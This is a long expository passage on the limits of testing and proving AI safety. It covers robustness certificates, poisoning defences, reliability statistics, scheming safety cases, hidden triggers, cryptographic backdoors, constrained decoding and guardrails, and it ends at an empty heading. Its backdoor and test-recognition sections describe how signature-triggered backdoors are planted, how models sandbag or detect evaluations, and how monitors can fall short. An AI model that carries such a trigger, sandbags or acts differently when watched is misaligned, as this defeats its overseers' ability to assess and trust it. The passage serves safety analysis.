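The same difficulty affects proofs about a language model's next token, which is a classification problem with one label per token in the vocabulary. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has 50,257 tokens, so a proof that its top choice stays the same requires 50,256 inequalities. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) attempted this for 50 inputs at each of three distances. At a distance of 0.002 between embeddings, the method certified 54% of the inputs, but some of its certificates were wrong. A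 larger safety margin removed the known errors but reduced the certified share to 40%. The researchers chose this margin because it passed 450 checks, which is a form of testing, so these certificates are weaker than the proofs in the competition.

A developer could instead use a Lipschitz bound, which limits how quickly a network's output can change as its input changes. Agarwal and colleagues object that this bound, too, relies on distance between embeddings rather than texts. They add that it becomes looser with every layer, and that enforcing it prevents a transformer from focusing sharply on the few words that matter.

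### Writing down what counts as harmful

Suppose someone solved the problem of distance. A 128-token response from GPT-2 has about 10^602 possible versions, but if the model always picks the most probable token, a verifier doesn't have to rule out each alternative separately. It can prove that the first token stays the same, take that token as given when checking the second, and continue through the response. The proof requires 128 × 50,256, or about 6.4 million, inequalities, and that number grows in proportion to the length of the response instead of exponentially.

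The greater difficulty is that this is the wrong property. A chatbot that answers "Certainly" instead of "Yes" has not violated a safety requirement. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) separates stability, which means that no token changes, from validity, which means that the model does not produce a specified harmful output. The paper compares advice to mix bleach with water and advice to mix it with ammonia, which produces a toxic gas. The two texts also begin with different words, but that difference is irrelevant to safety. For a classifier with few labels, the two properties are largely the same, since almost any change of label is an error.

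To prove validity in general, a verifier would need a definition of "harmful" that covers every possible text. Nobody can write such a definition as a short list of inequalities on the model's scores.

The picture generators in the competition suggest a way around this. Each one takes five numbers, including a distance, and draws a road scene with a vehicle at that distance. Even in greyscale, a picture of 32 by 32 pixels has about 10^2,466 possible versions, far more than the 10^654 responses of the language model described earlier. The designers attached a second network that estimates the distance from the picture, so the verifier had to prove only that the estimate stays within a given range. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 problems.

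So a huge output space does not rule out a proof. The proof was easier because the generators have only five inputs and produce the whole picture in one pass, with no random draws. The guarantee also depends on the second network's accuracy, because a picture that the network is wrong about can satisfy the proof and still show the vehicle at the wrong distance. The same limit applies to text if a trained guardrail is used to classify what is harmful, although researchers can prove some properties of the guardrail itself.

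### One token changes the rest

Ghitu and Wicker study how each token's dependence on earlier ones affects guarantees against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants bad examples in a model's training data.

In a standard defence for classifiers, the developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote on the label. A changed example belongs to only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Each changed vote reduces the winner's lead by at most two, so a lead of at least $2k+1$ votes survives any $k$ changes to the data.

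The same vote can choose a token. Suppose 100 models are completing the sentence "Mix the bleach with", and 61 vote for "water", 29 for "cold" and 10 for "ammonia". "Water" leads "cold" by 32 votes, so no set of 15 changes to the training data can alter the result. But an attacker who wants "ammonia" needs 26 changes, because "ammonia" must take 26 votes from "water" to win by 36 to 35. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm computes this larger number, which is the relevant one for safety because a change from "water" to "cold" does no harm.

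A guarantee for the tenth token depends on the previous nine being unchanged. If an attacker can change the third, the models vote on the tenth in a different context, and the original vote count no longer applies. A tester who certifies each token separately would therefore report false guarantees.

One solution is to fix a harmful phrase and count the votes for each of its tokens, given the tokens before it. The attacker has to win every vote, so the whole phrase requires at least as many changed training examples as its hardest token. Ghitu and Wicker report certifying more than 90% of cases against nine changed training examples, over stretches of more than 20 tokens. They also certified an agent's choice of tools against an attacker who could modify up to 0.5% of the data. For models trained on human preferences, they could guarantee that no token would change over a stretch of only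 eight tokens.

These are guarantees about generated text, so open-ended outputs don't remove all guarantees. But these guarantees apply only to one prompt at a time and to phrases that somebody has listed, and they require every model to run for every token. They also limit only what an attacker can achieve by changing the data, so they don't prevent harmful text that the models would produce without an attack.

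### Why "never" is false under ordinary sampling

As explained earlier, softmax gives every token a positive probability, so a model that samples from those probabilities could write any string. The chance may still be too small to matter. If the model gives the $V$ tokens in its vocabulary the scores $z_1, \dots, z_V$, the probability of token $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{z_j}}.$$

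Suppose the highest and lowest scores differ by at most 30 and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens. Then each token has a probability of at least $e^{-30}/128{,}000$, or about 7 × 10^-19, and an eight-token password has a probability of at least about 10^-145. The password is therefore possible, but at that probability nobody would ever see it. The total probability of all unacceptable responses is more useful to know, and researchers can sometimes compute a sound upper bound on it for a given prompt.

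Many developers sample only from the most probable tokens, for example the top 50. This gives some strings a probability of exactly zero, but which strings depends on the prompt. A user who already knows the password can ask the model to repeat it, and the model may well do so even if it always picks the most probable token. A filter that blocks every response containing the password makes the claim true, but the proof is then about a few lines of ordinary code and doesn't depend on the model's behaviour.

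This argument has less to do with output size than it seems. Digit classifiers often use softmax too, but they output the highest-scoring label. If a classifier instead sampled its label according to the ten probabilities, it would sometimes output a wrong digit, and any guarantee that it never does so would be false too.

### Generating and judging

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a direct relation between a generator's errors and a classifier's. The proof starts with a finite set of plausible texts, divided into a set $\mathcal{V}$ of valid texts and a set $\mathcal{E}$ of errors. A model trained on text that contains no errors gives each text $x$ a probability $\hat{p}(x)$, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to $\mathcal{E}$.

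The same model can serve as a classifier that answers the question "Is this text valid?" It answers yes if $\hat{p}(x) > 1/|\mathcal{E}|$ and no otherwise. Its error rate, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid"), is measured on a mixture that is half training text and half errors drawn uniformly at random. The theorem states that

$$\text{err} \ge 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

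Here $\delta$ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts it classifies as valid and their share of the training text.

The proof starts from the test mixture, which is half valid training text and half errors, so $2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of training text that the classifier rejects plus the share of errors that it accepts. The model generates each accepted error with probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the share of errors accepted is at most the probability that the model generates an accepted error. The share of training text rejected differs by at most $\delta$ from the probability that the model generates a rejected text. Rejected texts are either errors or valid texts, and each valid one has probability at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so together the valid ones have probability at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$.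 Adding these bounds gives the theorem.

With prompts, the theorem uses the ratio of the largest number of valid responses to any prompt to the smallest number of errors. A question about someone's birthday has two valid responses, the correct date and "I don't know", and 364 errors, the other dates, so the ratio is about 0.005. If the classifier is wrong 30% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.05, the model generates errors at least 54% of the time.

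The theorem supports the view that generating is harder than classifying, but only to a limited extent. Kalai and colleagues also show that, for multiple-choice questions with $C$ options and one correct answer, the generator's error rate is at least $2(1 - 1/C)$ times the lowest error rate that any model of the same type could achieve as a classifier. This factor is 1 for two options and 1.8 for ten, and it stays below 2 however many options there are.

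The bound is also weakest for the most open-ended tasks. If a request for a poem has as many valid responses as errors, the ratio is at least 1, and the theorem gives no information unless the classifier is worse than a coin flip. The bound is also strong only for well-calibrated models. Kalai and colleagues say that errors are inevitable only for base models, which have learned to imitate text but had no further training. A system that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors, and its $\delta$ is large. The theorem is therefore no reason to think that a safe generator is impossible.

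### How much the classifier proofs cover

The main objection to this view is that the proofs about classifiers never covered very much. Proofs of local robustness establish only that a network's label stays the same under small changes to chosen inputs. They don't establish that the label is correct, since a network that labels every picture "cat" is also perfectly robust.

Suppose each of the 3,072 numbers that make up a small colour picture can change by up to 8 steps out of 255. The resulting neighbourhood contains up to 10^3,780 pictures, so a proof about it covers far more cases than testing could. But it covers only about one part in 10^3,618 of all possible pictures of that size. Another benchmark in the competition tests whether a robot's vision system still recognises an object when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. The winning tool proved this in 93 of 100 cases,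 but a robot's owner can infer little from that about what happens when the camera moves by a centimetre.

Cordeiro and colleagues explain that verifiers use such neighbourhoods because nobody has a mathematical definition of the pictures that a network will receive in use. The small regions around known examples are a substitute, so the developer has to return to sampling to learn about new pictures. One network in the competition labelled 84% of 10,000 test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the correct label was stable for 66%, allowing changes of up to 2 steps. The 66% is an estimate from a sample, so it applies to future pictures only if they resemble the test pictures. Testers of language models have to make the same assumption. The developer can run the verifier on a new picture, but this can prove only that the label is stable, not that it is correct.

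The objection is weaker for ACAS Xu. Its networks have only five inputs, and its designers wrote down what the system should do. One requirement is that the network must not advise that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A proof of this covers a range of distances, angles and speeds, so it is a safety guarantee in the ordinary sense. The competition also includes controllers for which the verifier has to check every state within fixed limits. Losing guarantees like these would be serious, but they depend on having few inputs and a numerical definition of failure, and an image classifier has neither, even if it has only ten labels.

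## The view that inputs, not outputs, set the limit: hidden triggers and very low failure rates

On the view that inputs set the limit, passing tests guarantees little, mainly because nobody can test every input, and having few possible outputs does not help. Engineers first made this argument before language models existed, about software that controls aircraft and nuclear reactors, which has a narrow range of outputs.

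### One failure in a billion

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, asked how long a tester would have to run a flight-control system to show that it fails on at most one 10-hour flight in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement fails once every 10^10 hours on average, which is ten times stricter than the aviation limit of 10^-9 failures per hour. If the tester runs $n$ copies at once, the expected time to the first failure is $10^{10}/n$ hours, or 1,141,550 years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

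A single failure is also weak evidence. Suppose the tester wants to distinguish a good system from one that fails ten times as often, with a 5% risk of rejecting the good one and a 1% risk of accepting the bad one. The test then has to run until the third failure, which takes an expected 342 years with 10,000 copies.

Developers hoped to avoid the wait by extrapolating. Each bug they fix lowers the failure rate, so they fit a curve to the past rates to predict the rate after further fixes. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the curves for six programs to the required rate and estimated that finding the last necessary bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

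Redundancy does not avoid the problem either. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in 10^5 hours and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about once in 10^10 hours. But if they fail together once in 10^7 hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence predicts. A developer who multiplies the miss rates of several guardrails around a language model is also assuming that the failures are independent.

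Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, suggests instead multiplying the probability that the main system fails by the probability that its backup contains a fault. If a complex system fails on 1 in 10,000 demands and its simple backup has a 99% chance of containing no faults, both fail on at most one demand in a million. This assumes that a fault in the backup is independent of failures in the main system, which is more plausible than assuming that two complex programs fail independently. But the 99% has to come from a proof or from expert judgement about the backup.

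Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, came to the same conclusion as Butler and Finelli using Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with prior beliefs. If a tester starts with no opinion about the failure rate and the system runs for $t_0$ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another $t$ hours without failing is

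$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

So after 1,000 hours without a failure, the odds of another 1,000 failure-free hours are even, and even odds of a billion more would require a billion hours of testing. A tester who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours after testing for only 1,000 has to be almost convinced that the system is that reliable before the test begins. A developer's past record adds little. If ten out of ten similar systems met the requirement, the same reasoning gives the next one a probability of only 11/12, or 92%, of meeting it.

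Testing is difficult partly because many faults each cause failures very rarely. Littlewood cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in about 5,000 years of operation. Testers are unlikely to find any particular one, but a program may contain many of them.

In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stress that they never meant to set a fixed numerical limit. Computers had become fast enough to simulate much longer tests, but this made other doubts more important, such as whether the simulation and the program that judges its results can be trusted.

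### The argument applied to a language model

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind concluded that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It argued that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled person and a basic understanding of its own situation, and that Gemini had failed tests of these abilities.

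Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, object that systems capable of severe harm must typically be shown to have failure probabilities of around 10^-9, and that no known method can show this through black-box testing alone.

They give the figure without a unit, which matters because a service that handles a billion requests a day would still fail about once a day at a rate of 10^-9 per request. In aviation, the limit of 10^-9 per hour has a clear rationale. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that it leaves a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. A language model would need its own calculation, based on how many requests it handles and how much damage one failure could do.

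Barrett and colleagues' other objections don't depend on the figure. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness measured the same skill, noticing that a task required a change to a configuration file. A model might also be sandbagging, meaning deliberately performing below its ability, which DeepMind acknowledged but did not rule out. And a test that records only actions can't distinguish a model that doesn't understand its situation from one that understands it and chooses not to act. They conclude that the tests moderately support the claim that Gemini lacks the abilities as DeepMind measured them, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks them in deployment.

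### When test inputs differ from real inputs

The failures discussed so far are rare in both testing and use, but a failure can also be rare in testing and common in use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow and whose owner lives where it snows all winter.

Srivastava's main proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on certain inputs, called triggers. Triggers make up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of test inputs and a fraction $\delta$ of inputs in deployment. Loss measures harm on a scale from 0 to 1, and the unsafe model's average loss on triggers is higher by $L$. The tester runs $m$ random tests on one of the models, without knowing which, and estimates its average loss in deployment.

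The proof has three steps:

1. With probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, none of the tests contains a trigger. The results are then equally likely under either model, so any method of deciding which one it is will be wrong half the time on average.
2. The true average losses of the two models differ by at least $\delta L$. If the tester's estimate is closer to the wrong model's loss, it is therefore off by at least $\delta L/2$.
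3. Multiplying these gives a lower bound on the expected error for at least one of the two models:

$$\text{expected error} \ge \frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

Suppose triggers make up 1 in 10,000 test inputs but half of the inputs in use. Suppose also that the unsafe model always fails on triggers and never fails on other inputs, so $L = 1$. Its failure rate in use is then 50%, while the safe model's is 0%. After 1,000 tests, there is still a 90% chance that no trigger has appeared, and the expected error is at least $0.125 \times 0.905$, or about 0.11.

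Even this bound understates the error, because the proof counts only estimates that are closer to the wrong model. Counting every error doubles the bound to about 0.23. A tester who ran no tests and guessed a failure rate of 25% would be off by 0.25, so 1,000 tests can reduce the error by only about 0.02 at most.

Suppose an unsafe model fails when an input contains a hidden trigger, which is true of 0.01% of test inputs but half of the inputs in use. If 1,000 random tests produce no failures, the tester can put an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate. That bound is correct for the test distribution but not for the inputs in use. To have a 95% chance of including at least one trigger, the tester needs about 30,000 random tests. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.01% takes the same number of tests with no failures.

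The bound does not depend on the number of possible outputs, so it applies equally to an unsafe chatbot and to a digit classifier that misreads any digit written in green ink. A large output space can still allow more possible triggers. A generator takes its own earlier tokens as input, so the trigger could be a phrase that the model rarely writes. The bound covers this case too if $\varepsilon$ is the probability that a trial reaches the trigger, whether through the prompt or through the random draws.

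A tester who knows the size of the mismatch can correct for it. If no input is more than $W$ times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most $W$ times the failure rate in testing. With $W = 10$, a bound of 0.1% in testing becomes a bound of 1% in use. In the example, $W$ is at least 5,000, and establishing a bound of 1% in use would take about 1.5 million tests without a failure. For open-ended conversations, however, it is hard to put any limit on $W$.

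### Triggers that testers cannot find

Instead of drawing inputs at random, testers can look for snow or try many phrasings of a harmful request. Srivastava's bound is much weaker for testers who choose each input based on earlier answers. In the same example, it guarantees only that the expected error is at least about 0.00002.

This is because the proof places the triggers at random among all inputs. No search can find them faster than random guessing, but real users don't encounter them more often than random guessing would either. For a trigger to be common in use and still escape a determined search, somebody usually has to know where it is.

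A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes a model's output whenever the input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that whoever trains a classifier can use cryptography to plant a backdoor that testers cannot find by querying the classifier.

The construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone else can check the signature but cannot feasibly forge one. Suppose a bank hires a company to build a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The company adds a component that checks whether the small details of an application, such as the last digits of certain numbers, contain a valid signature for the rest. If they do, the classifier approves the loan. Otherwise, it behaves normally. The company can turn any application into a trigger by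 changing it slightly. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to activate the backdoor, and no feasible number of queries makes this likely.

This classifier has only two possible outputs, so the result is strong evidence that a small output space does not make behavioural testing reliable.

Srivastava describes a similar trigger that the people using the model create after training. Each input has two parts, and it is a trigger only if a secret function of the second part equals the first. If each part is 128 bits long, a random input has about 1 chance in 3 × 10^38 of being a trigger, but someone with the key can make every input a trigger. The proof requires that testers cannot compute the function. If they could, they could make a trigger by choosing any second part and calculating the matching first part.

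These results show that such models can exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. Srivastava says the bounds do not imply that typical models contain hidden triggers.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, also describes a limit on what an attacker can do by poisoning the training data. If the rule for recognising triggers reaches the model only through the labels of the training examples, a successful attack means that training has learned the rule from those examples. A defender who knows the training procedure and has as many labelled examples can therefore run it and learn the rule too. An attacker cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard to learn.

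Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret key was a single position in the input, the attack succeeded and the defender recovered the rule. When the key was designed to be infeasible to learn, the attack and the defender both did no better than chance.

This helps the defender only if someone first supplies labelled examples of triggers, and testers who have never seen the backdoor at work have none. Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors also remain possible, because they enter through the model's weights or the random numbers used in training instead of through labels.

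### Models that recognise tests

A trigger doesn't require an attacker. If a model can detect that it is being tested, the absence of a test can be the trigger. In Srivastava's bound, $\varepsilon$ is then close to 0 and $\delta$ close to 1. If $\varepsilon$ is exactly 0, the bound stays at $\delta L/4$ however many tests the tester runs.

Volkswagen sold diesel cars that worked this way. Their engine software recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Regulators were measuring a single quantity, so the deception did not depend on a large output space.

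Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers models that may recognise when they are being tested. If two models would produce the same test results with the same probabilities, no analysis of those results can tell them apart. Passing the tests therefore shows only that a model is one of those that behave well when tested, some of which may behave badly elsewhere.

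The difference can have an innocent cause, such as a model having learned habits that apply only to the format of common benchmarks. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small Llama model to comply when a prompt explicitly indicated an evaluation and to behave differently when the prompt only implied one. This took only ordinary fine-tuning, so the behaviour doesn't require an especially capable model.

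Evidence suggests that models can recognise tests without such training. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of tests and real interactions and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the test the higher rating 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Anthropic reported that year that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests.

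Open-ended outputs can help the tester here, because a chatbot may write "I think this is a test", which a digit classifier cannot do. But the tester gets no such clue if a model detects the test and doesn't mention it.

In an independent review from October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

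So the models' limited abilities mattered more than evidence about what they would choose to do. An argument from limited ability weakens as models improve, and it depends on models not sandbagging on ability tests.

### Testing on real usage and monitoring after release

The simplest reply is to draw the tests at random from real usage. If half of all real inputs are triggers, ten tests drawn this way have less than a 0.1% chance of including no triggers. This solves the problem of the car in the snow, and a chatbot developer can do the same by sampling from past conversations.

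The test inputs only need to match real usage approximately. Srivastava notes that if the total variation distance between the test distribution and real usage is $\tau$, the mismatch adds at most $\tau L$ to the error. But usage changes after a release, and an attacker with a secret key can wait until testing is over to use it. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a failure rate measured in one environment does not predict the rate in another.

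Monitoring after release removes the mismatch because it covers the inputs that users actually send. It can also produce very large samples. A service with a billion requests a day would need three days to collect the three billion failure-free requests that rule out a failure rate of 10^-9 at 95% confidence.

That would meet the 10^-9 standard, but only if the unit is a request, the model and its use stay the same, and the judge misses no failures. If the judge wrongly flags one response in 10,000, somebody also has to check about 300,000 false alarms.

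Monitoring also detects a failure only after it has happened, which may be acceptable for an insulting reply but not for a catastrophe. A developer can reduce the risk by expanding access gradually. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, after a million requests without a failure, the next million have only an even chance of being free of failures, but the next 100,000 have a 91% chance.

The monitors may also work less well than they appear to. In its October review, METR judged that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. It based this judgment on examples withheld from the public version of the report.

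### Inspecting a model's internals

A tester with access to a model's internals can look for a trigger's effects directly. A probe is a small program that reads a model's internal activity and guesses whether a particular condition holds, in this case whether the input is a trigger. Srivastava defines its quality as

$$\gamma = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1,$$

where sensitivity is the share of triggers that the probe flags and specificity is the share of other inputs that it leaves alone. The probe is useful only if $\gamma$ is above 0. A probe that flags inputs at random has a quality of exactly 0.

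An imperfect probe can still give an accurate estimate of how common triggers are. Suppose its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, so its quality is $\gamma = 0.8$, and it flags 30% of the inputs in use. If there were no triggers, it would flag 10% by mistake. The share of triggers is therefore $(0.30 - 0.10)/0.8$, or 25%. The number of samples needed grows with $1/\gamma^2$, so a probe with $\gamma = 0.1$ needs 64 times as many as this one.

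Srivastava also gives a sample size for estimating the model's total risk with a probe, but the proof contains an error, because the correction for inputs the probe misclassifies does not remove the bias. If the model in this example fails on every trigger and on no other input, its true failure rate is 25%, but the method would give about 17% however many samples the tester collected.

The method also requires samples from deployment. A tester who has these samples and can judge the responses doesn't need a probe, because about 740 judged responses are enough to estimate the failure rate to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. A probe is more useful when the judge cannot recognise a failure from the output, as with subtly sabotaged code.

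The probe's sensitivity is hard to measure in practice because doing so requires known triggers, and a tester who has them has already found the problem. Researchers can plant their own triggers and measure how many the probe detects, but a trigger that arose another way may look different inside the model. In the worst case, inspection fails altogether. For one family of training methods, Goldwasser and colleagues constructed backdoors that are undetectable even to someone with the complete weights and training data.

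## The view that outputs should be restricted to recover guarantees

A separate program can enforce limits on a model's outputs even when a hidden trigger changes what the model writes. For example, a bank that worries about a backdoor in its loan classifier can program its payment system to refuse any loan above $10,000 unless a person approves it. The limit holds on every input, including those with a trigger, and proving this requires verifying only the payment system.

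On this view, developers should attach guarantees to a small interface around the model instead of to the model itself. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) treats an agent as an untrusted component that may attempt any action, and places the enforcement entirely outside it. Instructions to the model are a poor substitute, because models in the tests of *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) did not reliably keep to an explicit list of permitted tools. When a separate program hid the other tools and checked every call, the rate of unauthorised calls fell to zero.

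### Constrained decoding

Software often needs a model's answer in a fixed format. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a city, a number of days and a temperature unit, which must be C or F. The model supplies the right information but leaves out some quotation marks, so the receiving program rejects the answer.

Constrained decoding prevents this by changing how the program picks each token. The developer writes a grammar, a set of rules that defines the permitted strings. Before each draw, a checker tests every token in the vocabulary and assigns zero probability to any token that would make it impossible to complete the text as a permitted string. It then scales up the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1. The model may stop only when the text is a complete permitted string.

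Suppose the grammar permits sums such as 1+2 and (1+2)+3. After "1", the checker allows "+", because "1+2" is a valid sum. It blocks ")" because no bracket is open, but would allow it after "(1".

The check is difficult because tokens do not match the units of the grammar. One token may contain half a word, such as "tru", or two closing brackets at once. Testing every token from scratch would take seconds per step, so developers use shortcuts, but several published ones let invalid strings through or blocked valid ones. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) presents a faster method built from standard components. Bhat and colleagues proved in Lean that a corrected version of it allows exactly the right tokens. While writing the proof, they found that the published design could let the model stop partway through a symbol.

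The theorem assumes nothing about the model's weights, its training or the prompt, so it supports a universal claim about a generator. Its assumptions concern the grammar and the vocabulary. For example, every character must be a token, and the grammar must have a separator, such as a new line, that can go between any two symbols without changing the meaning. Python may not meet the separator condition, because its line breaks and indentation carry meaning. The guarantee also covers only finished answers. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can keep to permitted tokens and still reach its length limit before completing a valid string.

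If the grammar permits only a few strings, the generator becomes a classifier. A medical assistant that can write only "self-care", "see a doctor" or "emergency" can never explain how to make an explosive, and a developer can confirm this by reading all three outputs. But it can still write "self-care" to someone having a heart attack. That failure depends on the input, so the developer still has to sample inputs to estimate how often it happens.

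A narrow grammar can even cause errors. Suppose a model would answer a question with "I don't know" 98% of the time, "yes" 1.5% of the time and "no" 0.5% of the time. If the grammar permits only "yes" and "no", the model answers "yes" 75% of the time, although it has almost no basis for either answer.

*Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) extends the method beyond grammar. It aims to guarantee that generated scripts finish and run without errors, though such scripts can still delete the wrong files.

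### Domain certification

A customer-service chatbot has to write free text, so a grammar would be too restrictive. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) instead limits such a system to a topic. It bounds the probability that the chatbot gives any particular off-topic answer, whatever the user types.

Their method, VALID, uses two models. The large model $L$ answers the user's prompt $x$. A much smaller guide model $G$, which has trained only on text about the permitted topic, never sees the prompt. It only computes how likely it would be to write the answer $y$ itself. If $y$ has $N$ tokens, the system accepts it only if

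$$\frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le 2^{kN},$$

where $k$ is a threshold that the developer chooses. Otherwise the large model tries again, up to $T$ times, after which the system declines to answer. The bound follows in three steps:

1. On any one attempt, the system can return $y$ only if the large model proposes it, which has probability $L(y \mid x)$, and it passes the check.
2. If $y$ passes, the check itself guarantees that $L(y \mid x)$ is at most $2^{kN} G(y)$. If $y$ fails, the system never returns it. Either way, the probability of returning it on that attempt is at most $2^{kN} G(y)$.
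3. There are at most $T$ attempts, so the probability that the whole system $M$ returns $y$ is at most $T$ times as large:

$$M(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y).$$

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side, so the bound holds for every prompt, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Suppose $k = 2$ and $T = 1$, so the large model may be at most four times as likely as the guide to write each token, on average. If the guide gives each token of a ten-token off-topic answer a probability of 1%, the bound on the probability that the system returns that answer is $4^{10} \times 0.01^{10}$, or about 10^-14. If an attacker makes the large model certain to write this answer, the ratio is 100 per token and the system rejects it. To pass the check, the attacker has to lower the large model's probability to 4% per token, and the chance that it writes all ten tokens is then about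 10^-14.

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. The medical test paired an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a 184-million-parameter guide and used general-knowledge questions as off-topic material. They set the threshold so that the system rejected 10% of on-topic answers. In all three settings, 95% of off-topic answers then had a bound below 10^-10. In the medical setting, the median bound was about 24 orders of magnitude below the probability that the unprotected model gave the same answer to an ordinary prompt.

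These bounds apply to one answer at a time, and there are many off-topic answers. Emde and colleagues recommend a bound of about 10^-9 for a service that receives 10 requests a second and whose owner can tolerate one answer from an off-topic set per year. But if the set contains 1,000 answers, each with a probability of 10^-9, the service could give one of them about 315 times a year.

Adding up the bounds for all off-topic answers of $N$ tokens gives $2^{kN} \cdot T$ times the total probability that the guide assigns to them. With $k = 2$ and $T = 1$, the multiplier is about a million for ten tokens and 10^77 for 128 tokens. At 128 tokens the summed bound is useless, because no realistic guide gives off-topic text a low enough probability to offset the multiplier. So a huge output space rules out a useful bound on the total, even though the bound on each answer still holds. Emde and colleagues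 acknowledge that they cannot compute the total, and they certify only the worst case in a finite sample of off-topic answers.

The guide also evaluates the answer without the question. "Once a year" is a sensible answer to a question about tax returns, so a tax chatbot might give it to someone who asks how often to shower. Because the guide is small, it may not distinguish a statement from its opposite. VALID can keep a medical chatbot from discussing tax fraud, but it is unlikely to stop the chatbot from giving bad medical advice.

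### Guardrails with certified risk

Harmful advice is often on topic, so developers also use guardrails that score the content. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) runs one while the model writes. Whenever the model seems to have finished a sentence, the guardrail scores the text so far. If the risk is too high, the program deletes the last sentence and the model writes another. If this keeps happening, the program disturbs the model's stored calculations to push it towards different text.

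To certify the system, the developer runs it on a set of calibration prompts. The guardrail gives each response a risk score between 0 and 1, and a formula turns the average score into an upper bound at a chosen confidence level. If every score is zero, this bound equals the sampling bound for a test with no failures. The inequalities in the theorem's proof apply only to the average, although the theorem's wording suggests that the bound covers each individual response. The certificate is therefore a rate claim, and it depends on users' prompts resembling the calibration prompts.

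In tests on two sets of harmful requests with added attack text, every certified configuration kept the average risk below the chosen limit of 10%. However, the risk score comes from the same guardrail that does the filtering. If the guardrail misclassifies a dangerous recipe as harmless, the recipe passes the filter and also lowers the measured risk. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the guardrail's quality.

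They also present a theorem that rewriting one sentence at a time gives the same distribution of texts as discarding every unsafe response and starting again. This is false in general. Suppose a model is equally likely to begin with sentence A or sentence B. Both are safe, but 99% of A's continuations are unsafe and none of B's are. Discarding unsafe responses and starting again would leave about 1% of responses beginning with A, whereas rewriting only the last sentence would leave half. This error doesn't affect the risk certificate, because the certificate relies on measured scores instead of on the theorem.

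### Verifying the guardrail

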